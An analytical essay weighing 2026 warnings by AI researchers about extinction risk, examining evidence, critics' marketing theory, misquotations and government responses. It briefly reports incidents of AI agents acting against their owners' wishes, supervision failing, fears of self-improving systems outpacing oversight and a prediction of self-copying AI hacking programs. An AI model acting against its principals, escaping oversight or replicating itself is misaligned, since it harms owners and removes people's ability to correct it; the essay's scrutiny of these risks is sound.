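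In 2023, the claim that AI agents sometimes act against their owners' wishes rested on speculation or laboratory evidence. By September 2026 there had been public incidents, which Coxon called "warning shots" in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. There is also new evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, though much of it comes from the companies. In August Anthropic judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe to be low, but said it was less confident than before and saw early signs of acceleration, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's assessment.

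Other claims are old. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control, but Bengio had said in 2023 that nobody knew how to do that. Hubinger gave no calculation for his 10 percent estimate, which matches the median that AI researchers gave in December 2024. His estimate may rest on things he has seen at work, but a reader who had already counted the researchers' estimates shouldn't raise her own much because of his.

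Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". Both fear systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. The 2026 incidents support their argument indirectly, by showing that supervision fails at the present level of ability. People still disagree about how much harder supervision will get as AI improves.

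Coxon's most distinctive claim was that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and admit their fear in private. If he is right, preference falsification was still hiding concern inside the companies in 2026, as Hendrycks had said of researchers in 2023. Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to this, since they were describing their own opinions and still worked there. They are much weaker as independent witnesses to the danger, because they had worked with Coxon and seen the same internal results. An anonymous survey of staff at every large AI company would test his claim better than more posts would.

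Several critics suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted the same timing, and Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry itself had imposed the story. This theory explains a company's own announcements better than it explains Coxon's accusation that his former employers were gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to help sell their shares. Benthall's stronger objection is that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard and that nobody had said which outcomes are "similarly bad" to extinction. That criticism is fair to Marks, whose phrase it was, but Hubinger named a mechanism that can be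 debated.

The warning also changed as it spread. Hubinger had said "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times quoted him correctly, but the summary above the article gave the figure as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", and attributed it to more than one researcher. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. In the TVW programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median estimate among surveyed AI researchers was about a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey had asked about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, which people could survive. Neither change is large, but both made the claim more frightening, as one would expect if vivid versions spread best.

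Concern seems to have changed differently among people who had worried for years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He can't have got his general concern from Coxon. He reported a change in timing, and faster progress is a good reason for that. LeCun, by contrast, still thought the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover was overblown and saw centralised control of AI as the greater danger.

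Officials also split. In *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Stan (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their risks. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute tests the systems itself, so its letter is better evidence than a politician's alarm. But the institute was as careful as the Bletchley delegates had been. It wrote of potentially significant harm and, in the passages Burnham read out to MPs, did not mention extinction.

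The institute also warned that the industry's safety measures may be inadequate, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). If the institute is right, governments did too little after 2023, whatever one thinks of the headlines. Hashim and colleagues reported that by 4 December, the US Congress had three serious bills before it, all of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Three and a half years after hundreds of experts called the danger a global priority, Congress was still debating a public safety test of the most capable models.

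Coxon has made a prediction that his critics can check. He told the BBC that he expected a very large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some extremely severe and perhaps involving AI programs that copy themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). If 2027 is quiet, he will have been wrong about the danger he thought nearest. If the incidents do happen, people will know that AI has become a much worse security problem, but they will still have to ask how that could lead to extinction.
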